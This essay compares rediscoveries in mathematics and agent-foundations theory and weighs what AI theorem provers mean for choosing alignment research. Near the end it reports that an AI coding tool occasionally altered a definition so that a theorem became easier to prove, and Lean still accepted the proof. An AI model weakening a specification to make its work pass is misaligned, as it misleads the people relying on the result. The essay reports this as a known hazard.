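In 2018 Whitty thought computerised proof would make duplicates rarer, especially rediscoveries, because mathematicians might have to get every proof formally checked before anyone took it seriously. Mathematics would then become more regulated, more uniform and more expensive, and large coordinated groups would do most of it. Whitty's example was the fifteen-author, computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem about finite groups.

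Whitty was wrong about the need for large groups. Models now write formal proofs themselves, and one doctoral student with a commercial model could reach a result at the same time as two professors. He was probably right that mathematics would become more uniform, but that uniformity seems to have had the opposite effect from the one he expected. People who give the same question to the same tool are more likely to get the same answer.

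Whitty also thought that simultaneous discovery might give way to "races between teams competing to be the first". That describes OpenAI and Anthropic well, except that their races have been ending in near-ties, which count as simultaneous discoveries. We still can't say that duplicates have become more common as a share of all results. We have another list of a few striking pairs but don't know the total number of results, and OpenAI's October batch alone covered 372 problems.

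He may be right about rediscovery, because a model can search the literature more thoroughly than a person, and AI searches have already found forgotten solutions to some of Erdős's problems. But in the case of unclonable encryption, Ananth remembered the published scheme himself.

### New definitions from AI

The best evidence that AI can originate a mathematical concept comes from OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, part of the October batch. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even finding an answer close to the best one is hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She said that OpenAI's version "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a quick test can detect mistakes. Specialists already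 had several such codes, but Moshkovitz found that the model's recursive construction was not one of the familiar ones.

The code is a new object, and no other model is known to have produced it. But the model built it to settle an existing problem, and it is too early to say whether the code will make new questions possible, as set theory did. Moshkovitz still suspects that there may be a proof using a more natural, known code.

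Opinions about the November proofs are similarly mixed. 张 cites Tom Gur of Cambridge, who thinks the work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Fortnow, however, describes Anthropic's proof as adapting a theory that Strassen had already created. Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that settling P versus NP will take new techniques, and that AI won't come up with them on its own.

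These cases don't fairly test whether AI can create frameworks, because people asked the models to answer questions, not to find new ones. They are also a poor test of whether models would duplicate each other's frameworks. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help, and it was one of 722 manuscripts that the company released together. If two models introduced equivalent definitions under different names in papers like that, readers might take a long time to notice, as they did with Whitehead's theory of dimension and matroids. A model could probably check the equivalence quickly, but somebody would have to suspect it first.

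## Independent discovery in agent foundations

If mathematicians mostly duplicate answers to posed problems, duplicates should be rare in agent foundations, where much of the work consists of new definitions. Two of the field's questions are how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved, and how programs should act when they can read each other's code. Researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have published influential answers to both, but people outside the field had already been working on them for decades.

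### Probabilities for unproved statements

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give it a 10 per cent chance of being a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as likely as A, and in logic every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is a 7, a reasoner must therefore be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised by 1950 that the theory suits only someone who already knows all the consequences of what they know.

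*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats probabilities as prices. For every statement there is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day a reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for each share, and must buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. The traders are programs that see the prices and decide what to buy and sell, using computing time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

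A reasoner that keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever is not a logical inductor. Suppose a trader buys one share a day and the proof comes out on day 100. The trader has risked at most $50 by then, and afterwards gains 50 cents a day at no risk.

A trader can even profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose shares in two statements cost 20 and 30 cents, and there is a proof that at least one of the statements is true but no proof of either one alone. Ten shares of each together cost $5 and are worth at least $10. To allow for such cases, the definition values a trader's shares under every combination of true and false that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out.

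Any pattern that a fast program can detect is a chance to profit until the prices reflect it. A logical inductor therefore eventually assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, provided that no fast method predicts the digits. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the inductor comes to assign them high probabilities, often long before anyone proves them. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow, though the algorithm is far too slow to use.

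### Prices that no trader can beat

The main difficulty in constructing a logical inductor is that prices and trades depend on each other. For example, the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders profit by buying it, and false at 50 cents or more, so they profit by selling it. If traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they can profit at any price.

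Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Suppose a trader buys 1 − 2*p* shares at price *p*, where a negative number means a sale. It buys 0.6 of a share at 20 cents, sells 0.6 at 80 cents and does nothing at 50 cents, so 50 cents is a safe price.

With many statements, the same idea requires a stronger theorem. Suppose a rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain, whichever statements turn out to be true.

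A computer can find these prices only approximately. The algorithm allows the trader to gain up to 2^(−*n*) dollars on day *n*, which adds up to less than $1 over all the days. To handle every trader at once, it gives each a budget and combines them into one large trader, which would make unlimited profits if any of them could.

### Was anybody else close?

The reader who suggested logical induction in reply to Wentworth's question had looked at the earlier work and judged that nobody had come close before Garrabrant. This seems right for the theory as a whole, but the central step in the construction was already at least eleven years old.

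*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a game about a series of events, such as whether it will rain each day. In every round a sceptic announces a continuous rule for how many shares to buy at each price, and a forecaster then chooses the price. If the rule gives zero at some price, the forecaster chooses that price. Otherwise the sceptic buys at every price or sells at every price, because a continuous rule can't change sign without passing through zero. The forecaster then chooses $1 if the sceptic is buying and $0 if the sceptic is selling. With these choices, the sceptic never gains. Against the trader who buys 1 − 2*p* shares, the forecaster would choose 50 cents, just as the logical inductor does.

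Vovk and colleagues also discuss a counterexample by the statistician Philip Dawid, in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. This is another form of the statement that refers to its own price. They answer that the forecasts settle near 50 per cent, and that an observer who can see them only to a finite precision will find nothing wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly interpret their continuity condition as a limit on how precisely traders can see the prices. Like Garrabrant and colleagues, Vovk and colleagues combined many betting strategies into one before choosing a forecast.

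The 2005 result covers one yes-or-no event at a time, but a companion paper, *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, extends it to forecasts made up of many numbers. The idea was not entirely new then either. Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* derives such forecasts from a lemma by Leonid Levin, who also discovered NP-completeness in Moscow. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (2007) names the key lemma after both Levin and Takemura, though the survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) credits Vovk, Takemura and Shafer with proposing the method.

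Garrabrant and colleagues cite well over a hundred works, but none by Vovk or Shafer. They credit the use of betting markets to a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock. They probably found the continuity argument independently, though the missing citations don't prove it. Within eight months of their paper, Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) generalised logical inductors and noted that Vovk and colleagues had investigated similar ideas in a simpler setting.

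Garrabrant and colleagues needed a good deal that the forecasting papers lacked. In those papers, events are settled one after another, but a mathematical statement may never be settled, so the group had to decide what an unsettled share is worth and when a trader has run out of money. They also had to prove that their single criterion implies the other properties.

People who worked on the logical problem had made less progress. Abram Demski developed a computable method in 2012 whose probabilities eventually become consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that they are sensible before then. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined probabilities that have many attractive properties but that no program can approximate. Garrabrant and co-authors produced three more partial solutions in 2016, so the closest competing work may have come from the same people who developed logical induction.

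This is similar to 1948, when several engineers had Shannon's capacity formula but only Shannon had the coding theorem. Statisticians had the technique for logical induction but no particular interest in unproved theorems, while philosophers and logicians had the problem, so someone had to know about both. It is hard to say how long that would have taken without Garrabrant, because most of the people likely to have tried have read the paper. If the people who hadn't heard of it would take five years on average to rediscover it, the chance of no rediscovery in the ten years since 2016 is about 14 per cent. If they would take twenty years on average, the chance is 61 per cent.

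### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so the standard advice for a single round is to defect, and two players who follow it get 1 each instead of 2.

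In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know they are alike will make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate. The argument is controversial because it relies on a vague notion of similarity. It becomes precise if each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing.

A simple program then makes cooperation safe. It compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. (A standard trick from the theory of computation lets a program contain a complete description of itself.) If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

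This program has been rediscovered repeatedly. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) dates R. Preston McAfee's paper to 1984 and J. V. Howard's to 1988. Ariel Rubinstein discussed the same kind of program in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Moshe Tennenholtz published it again in 2004. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues write that Tennenholtz "reproduced this result", but don't say whether he or Howard knew of the earlier versions. They don't mention Rubinstein, and they cite McAfee's paper without naming a journal, so it may have been hard to find.

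Tennenholtz also introduced the more general concept of program equilibrium, a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by replacing their own. Within eight years, Lance Fortnow and several other researchers had published general theorems about which outcomes such programs can reach, and about games with more than two players. McAfee and Howard had the program, but it seems to have led to little further work until someone connected it with a wider theory, much as Karp did for Cook's theorem.

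### Cooperation by proof

The program that looks for identical code is brittle. If two people write it even slightly differently, say with an extra blank line in one version, their programs will defect against each other. Simulating the opponent doesn't help, because each program would have to simulate the other's simulation of itself, and so on. In 2011 Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge looked for pairs of choices consistent with both programs' rules. But there may be several such pairs, or none, so this doesn't always determine what the programs should do.

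Barasz and colleagues study a program they call FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as those axioms prove only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will too.

When FairBot meets itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since each program would defect if it failed to find a proof that the other cooperates. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, implies that the programs cooperate. It states that if a system like Peano arithmetic can prove that a given statement is true if it has a proof in that system, then the system can also prove the statement.

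If the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. That reasoning uses only FairBot's own rule, so it can be formalized in Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can then prove that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, and each gets 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives this short derivation in an appendix.

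The argument also works when the two programs have different code. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. A proof of A makes the second program cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first cooperate. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both true, and Löb's theorem applies to "A and B" as before.

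In an unpublished draft, Vladimir Slepnev gave the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues included the proof with his permission. They don't report a second discoverer, even though Löb's theorem had been in print for almost thirty years when McAfee wrote about programs reading each other's code. As with Gilmer's use of entropy, the tool was old and the argument was short, but as far as anyone knows, only one person thought of it.

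Barasz and colleagues then improved on FairBot, which cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3. Their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates. It has to search for the extra proof in a system slightly stronger than Peano arithmetic, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that a search for a proof will fail.

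They also proved that some check of this kind is unavoidable within a large class of programs, those that decide only by what they can prove about other programs' choices. Any such program that cooperates with FairBot and bases its choice only on how the opponent will treat it must also cooperate with the blind cooperator. This theorem and PrudentBot went well beyond the idea common to McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz.

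Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length. Barasz and colleagues remarked that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem with such limits. Andrew Critch nevertheless proved a new one in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and a related paper appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Critch looked for the 2016 result largely because Paul Christiano believed that such a result should exist. By then the question had almost been posed explicitly, and others could have worked on it too.

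### Older objects under new names

Some of the field's frameworks turn out to rest on older mathematics. A Cartesian frame, which Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2020, is a table with a row for each choice an agent can make and a column for each state of its environment. Each entry is the world that results from that choice and that state. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, the rows could be "take it" and "leave it", and the columns "rain" and "no rain".

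In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant writes that Cartesian frames are mathematically "exactly Chu spaces". Po-Hsiang Chu had described the construction behind Chu spaces in 1979, for reasons unrelated to agents. Garrabrant explains that the new name reflects a new interpretation, which draws attention to different mathematical questions. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, a later post in the same series, consists mostly of standard facts about Chu spaces and explanations of what they mean for agents.

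Garrabrant pointed out the match with Chu spaces when he introduced Cartesian frames, so it is hard to tell whether he rediscovered the object or borrowed it. His slides, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant 2020), list the idea's "conceptual parents" as game theory, Judea Pearl's theory of causality and Marcus Hutter's model of an agent. The list does not include Chu spaces, which suggests that he came to the idea by studying agency.

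His contribution is clearest in the definitions of control and observation. The agent controls a fact if some row makes it true in every column and another makes it false in every column. Here the agent controls whether it has the umbrella. If it can also look out of the window before deciding, the table gains the rows "take it only if it rains" and "take it only if it doesn't", and the agent can observe the rain. An agent can never both observe and control the same fact. If it could, it would have a row that makes the fact false when it is true and true when it is false, which is impossible. People who studied Chu spaces for other purposes had little reason to ask about this. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild later presented the framework to philosophers in *Cartesian Frames* (2021) as a way of describing an agent's available acts, and stated in the abstract that it uses the mathematics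 of Chu spaces.

Infra-Bayesianism has a less exact match. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and does well if one of them is true. But the world is usually more complicated than any hypothesis the reasoner can handle. Kosoy therefore allowed hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis about a sequence of 0s and 1s might be only that every second digit copies the one before it. Formally, such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. Kosoy proved that a forecaster can learn to predict the copied digits even if the other digits follow no pattern.

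Philosophers and statisticians had long used sets of probability distributions to represent uncertainty that a single number can't express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* says such models have "a long pedigree", and its *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* lists work by the philosopher Isaac Levi from 1974 onwards. Kosoy and Alex Appel later developed infra-Bayesianism, which their series of posts, *Infra-Bayesianism*, says "builds on" imprecise probability. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, the newer theory's basic objects generalise the sets used in the older one.

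The older theory had a well-known difficulty with new evidence. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You win if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, you are told so and can bet on red or black. Before the draw, planning to bet on black gives a 2/3 chance of winning whatever the proportions, while planning to bet on red could give as little as 1/3, so a cautious person plans to bet on black. But after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black could be as low as 0, while the chance of red is at least 1/3. A cautious person who simply updates every distribution in the set will therefore abandon the plan and bet on red.

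Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by tracking what would have happened if the evidence had been different (here, yellow would have won anyway). This rule was not new either. When a reader suggested that nobody had found a good rule for imprecise probabilities, one of the theory's developers replied that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent one in 1993. The developer thought the main novelty was the combination with reinforcement learning theory, which studies how an agent can learn from rewards.

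Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, presents finite factored sets as an alternative to Pearl's causal diagrams, inspired by Pearl but formally quite unlike them. The framework describes each possible world by a list of separate factors, such as the results of two coin tosses. Two variables are orthogonal if they depend on no factor in common. The two tosses are orthogonal, but the first toss and whether the tosses match are not, because both depend on the first toss.

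Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent for every assignment of probabilities to the factors. The first of two coin tosses is therefore not orthogonal to whether the tosses match. If the second coin is fair, you learn nothing about the match from the first toss, but if the second coin usually lands heads, you learn a good deal. The framework also orders variables in time. The first toss comes before the match because the match depends on everything the first toss depends on and more.

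Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, prove a similar theorem about what they call structural independence. Garrabrant is an author of both papers, and the later one extends his idea, so it isn't a second discovery. Pearl's theory is an acknowledged influence, so that comparison isn't evidence of independent discovery either.

### What six cases can show

The share of these results that counts as duplicated depends almost entirely on the standard used. Of the six results considered here (logical induction, the program that looks for identical code, Löbian cooperation, Cartesian frames, infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets), only the identical-code program has a duplicate that contains the whole result. If an older version of the central object or step is enough, logical induction, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism also count, for a total of four.

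Even if the six were a random sample, one in six would be compatible with a true rate from under 1 to 64 per cent, and four in six with a rate from 22 to 96 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because these are some of the field's best-known results, Garrabrant is an author of three, and five come from people connected with MIRI. They are better evidence about how one small group works than about agent foundations as a whole.

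Still, independent discoveries in agent foundations look broadly like those in the rest of mathematics. The identical-code program is a short answer to a question that arises as soon as programs can read each other, and people found it repeatedly. Like well-quasi-orders, tables and sets of probability distributions are simple enough to be useful in unrelated fields. The more elaborate theories built on them have no known second discoverer, but elaborate theories are rarely duplicated in other fields either, and these are only five to ten years old.

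No two groups reached any of the six results within months of each other, although such near-simultaneous discoveries often happen after a new method makes a famous conjecture approachable. The probability model predicts this for a field with few people, so it doesn't mean the results were especially hard to find. A problem that only five people are working on may go without a second solution for years, even if each of them would have had a good chance of solving it eventually.

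Researchers in the field also recognised the older mathematics behind their frameworks within a year, whereas recognising the match between Whitehead's theory and matroids took 120 years. The difference may reflect careful reading or better ways to search the literature. But other matches may still be unnoticed. Finite factored sets, for instance, may have an equivalent in a field that neither Garrabrant nor Pearl's followers read.

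## What duplication implies for choosing theoretical alignment work

Theoretical researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, can prove existing conjectures or look for new definitions. If other mathematicians or AI systems will soon prove the conjectures anyway, looking for definitions seems the better use of a career. The timing matters a great deal because many alignment researchers expect to need their results before AI systems become too capable to correct.

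### Results needed by a deadline

Suppose these researchers need a result within *T* years, and everyone except one particular theorist would find it at a constant rate *h*. The others then find it in time with probability

1 − e^(−*hT*).

If the theorist would succeed in time with probability *q*, whatever the others do, working on the problem raises the chance of having the result by *q* × e^(−*hT*), where e^(−*hT*) is the chance that everyone else fails.

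At *h* = 0.03, roughly Clancy's rate for a typical idea, the others have a 14 per cent chance of finding the result within five years. At *h* = 0.5, an average wait of two years, they have a 92 per cent chance. A theorist who was certain to succeed by then would therefore add 86 percentage points in the first case and 8 in the second. If a missing definition has the lower rate and an equally useful stated conjecture has the higher one, the definition is the better choice even for a theorist who is only about a tenth as likely to find it as to settle the conjecture.

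| Rate per year | Others succeed within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The advantage shrinks as the deadline gets closer. With one year left, the same theorist would add 97 points by finding the definition and 61 by proving the conjecture, since the others would probably not finish either one in time.

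### What AI provers do to the rate

*h* has risen quickly for stated problems. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. Expert referees accepted at least one solution to seven of the problems. A month earlier, several models given 30 minutes had solved none of them. The problems were fairly small, each with a human proof of at most eight pages.

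Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI soon solved ten problems for which mathematicians had made no progress on the main result in at least a decade. He reports that each cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried. In October OpenAI's model solved under 10 per cent of a much larger collection. If a new generation of models arrived every three months and solved a tenth of the remaining problems, 88 per cent would be solved within five years, which corresponds to an *h* of about 0.42. The remaining problems would tend to be harder, but the models would also be better, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

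Someone still has to ask a model to prove a conjecture. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, writes that the barrier is often just asking the right question. Once people knew which ten problems OpenAI had solved, they got two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable, to prove one of the results in an ordinary chat window. Conjectures in alignment theory are obscure, so *h* could stay near zero even for one that a model could solve in an afternoon. That undermines the claim that others will prove it anyway, but it is a poor reason to spend a year on a proof by hand, because the theorist can give the conjecture to a model first.

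### Whether the rate for definitions is rising too

Nobody has measured how well AI systems find conjectures and frameworks. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this work at least as important as proving theorems, but they have no concrete proposal for testing AI systems on it.

The available reports suggest that AI speeds up part of the work. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) describe using AI in their own work on the theory of machine learning. They already had the idea, which was roughly that if a long enough chain of agents collectively has access to all the data, one of the agents should quickly reach the best linear prediction. The model turned this into precise definitions and statements, which they considered an imperfect but great first draft. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls a theorem that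 was easy to state exactly and to prove. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to express.

Agent foundations researchers have had less success getting new ideas from models. In *AI for agent foundations etc*, a LessWrong discussion from March 2026, one researcher reported trying to delegate a task to a model about once a day. The researcher found the models good at finding known facts and occasionally able to complete a dense proof, but "almost always useless" for anything novel. The discussion predates the models of autumn 2026, one of which invented a new code to prove the Unique Games Conjecture.

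If AI has raised *h* for definitions from 0.03 to 0.1, the chance that someone else finds a given definition within five years has risen from 14 to 39 per cent. In that case, a theorist who is sure to succeed still adds about seven times as much by finding the definition as by proving a stated conjecture with an *h* of 0.5. If the rate for definitions also reached 0.5, this advantage would disappear. The argument for working on definitions therefore depends on AI remaining better at proofs than at definitions, no matter how rarely mathematicians duplicated frameworks in the past.

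### Why a rare result may not be the best choice

A low *h* is partly a sign of low value, since a result may have only one discoverer because nobody else wanted it. The definition loses its tenfold advantage if it is likely to be less than a tenth as useful as the proof, and most new definitions are never used outside the paper that introduced them. A theorist should look for results that many people would use but few are trying to find, as with Shannon's coding theorem, though such results are hard to recognise in advance.

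A small speed-up can also matter more than the calculation suggests, because nobody knows when the deadline will come. Suppose it could come at any time, with an average wait of five years, or a rate *d* of 0.2 a year. The chance that it comes before anyone else has the result is *d*/(*h* + *d*), which is 87 per cent for the definition and 29 per cent for the conjecture. The definition's advantage falls from about tenfold to threefold, because the deadline may come in the first year or two, before anyone else has proved the conjecture. The time needed to apply a result has a similar effect. If engineers need three years to build something from a theorem, a five-year deadline leaves two years to prove it.

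Duplication can also be valuable, because independent agreement is some evidence that a definition is right. Suppose a definition has an even chance of being right, and another theorist would arrive at it 30 per cent of the time if it is right and 3 per cent of the time if it is wrong. If the other theorist does arrive at it, the probability that it is right rises to 91 per cent. But if the two learned from the same people, and the other theorist would therefore arrive at it 15 per cent of the time even if it is wrong, the probability rises only to 67 per cent.

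*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes two approaches to the question of when two minds that make the same predictions must have concepts that translate into each other, one by Wentworth and David Lorell and the other by Sam Eisenstat. The approaches may be converging. A proof that they lead to the same definition would be a reason to trust that definition, though a weaker one than the agreement between Church and Turing, since everyone involved belongs to a small field. A theorist who avoided the question because others were already working on it would lose the chance to provide this evidence.

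Treating definitions and proofs as separate jobs is also risky. Church and Turing defined computation to settle a stated question, and mathematicians often discover that a definition is wrong while working on a proof. AI can do some of this too. While checking an open problem for Levine, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis.

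### Posing problems for other people

A theorist can also help without proving anything, by turning a vague concern into a problem that others can solve. If a year of this work raises *h* from 0.03 to 0.5, the chance that others find the answer within the five years rises from 14 per cent to about 86 per cent, even if nobody makes progress in the first year.

The UK AI Security Institute has made this its strategy. Its alignment team sketches safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is safe) and looks for gaps in them. It then tries to state the gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, and to fund specialists who don't yet work on alignment. The Alignment Project, which funds this kind of research, has more than £15 million. The institute also hopes for new concepts. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* compares them to entropy,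 which made information theory far more tractable.

*Competing with sampling*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), provides some evidence that a well-posed goal helps. It says that ARC's theoretical work went faster in 2025 than at any time since at least 2022, mostly because ARC had adopted a more concrete goal. The goal is to estimate a neural network's average output from its weights, at least as efficiently as by running the network on random inputs. ARC has since turned a version of this goal into an open contest.

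Only part of ARC's programme is ready for outsiders. Michael Winer of ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) that different academics could each take the estimation problem for a kind of system they know well. Problems involving real-world data still require too much background to hand over. Another aim is to detect when a network produces a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, but Winer says nobody has turned this into a well-defined conjecture.

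Levine has published open problems to attract mathematicians. One is to find how long FairBot's search for proofs must be before two copies are sure to cooperate. Fable wrote about 200 pages of problems in one night, and Levine had Sol check whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant. Precise problems are evidently no longer scarce, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

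Some researchers doubt that the important problems can be handed over at all. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong discussion from 2026, one commenter thought it wasn't feasible to direct newcomers to the important parts, because those parts require living with unresolved questions for years. Another thought many of the problems were ill-defined or too hard. For example, some decision theories require an account of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. No such situation exists, so philosophers would first have to decide what properties it should have. A third recalled that MIRI tried to carve out problems for mathematicians around 2012 to 2014 and later mostly gave up on completing its technical agenda in time.

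These objections apply more to the conceptual core of agent foundations than to ARC's estimation problems. Someone who accepts them can still pose problems wherever doing so preserves what made the question important.

### Which work to leave to AI

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a personal note written from inside UK AISI, argues that the main shortage is of people who can turn vague concerns into precise questions and judge which ones matter. A model can suggest twenty ways to formalise "deceptive alignment", but Africa did not expect that, within 18 months, models would be able to judge which one captures the real worry. The note therefore urges funders to stop paying for routine technical work and fund formalisation and new proof strategies instead. Africa expected AI to automate well-defined theory 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine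 learning, but the proofs of autumn 2026 suggest a shorter lag.

Others have proposed a similar division. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, want AI to take over well-specified problems so that researchers have time for vaguer and riskier ones. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, an undated grant proposal, proposes that a person write the definitions and theorem statements and leave most of the proofs to AI. It reports that an AI coding tool occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the resulting proof.

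In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he became ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano argues for doing conceptual work now. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, even a successful effort to slow AI development would probably gain only months or years, and AI systems might still produce "slop" when asked for conceptual research. ARC is also hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible. Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals only about a 10 per cent chance of success.

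Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about eventually automating conceptual work. He would first automate research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then use a great deal of that automated research to help automate the rest safely. If that works before the deadline, *h* will rise for definitions too, and definitions that people find now will have saved less time.

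The disagreement is partly about whether people can tell a good AI-written definition from a bad one. Mathematicians can test a definition by proving what should follow from it, and the Lean proposal includes such tests. But a definition can pass every test and still fail to capture the concern it was meant to formalise. Africa knew of no good benchmark for formalisation and suggested, with little confidence, that researchers test the leading models directly on that task.
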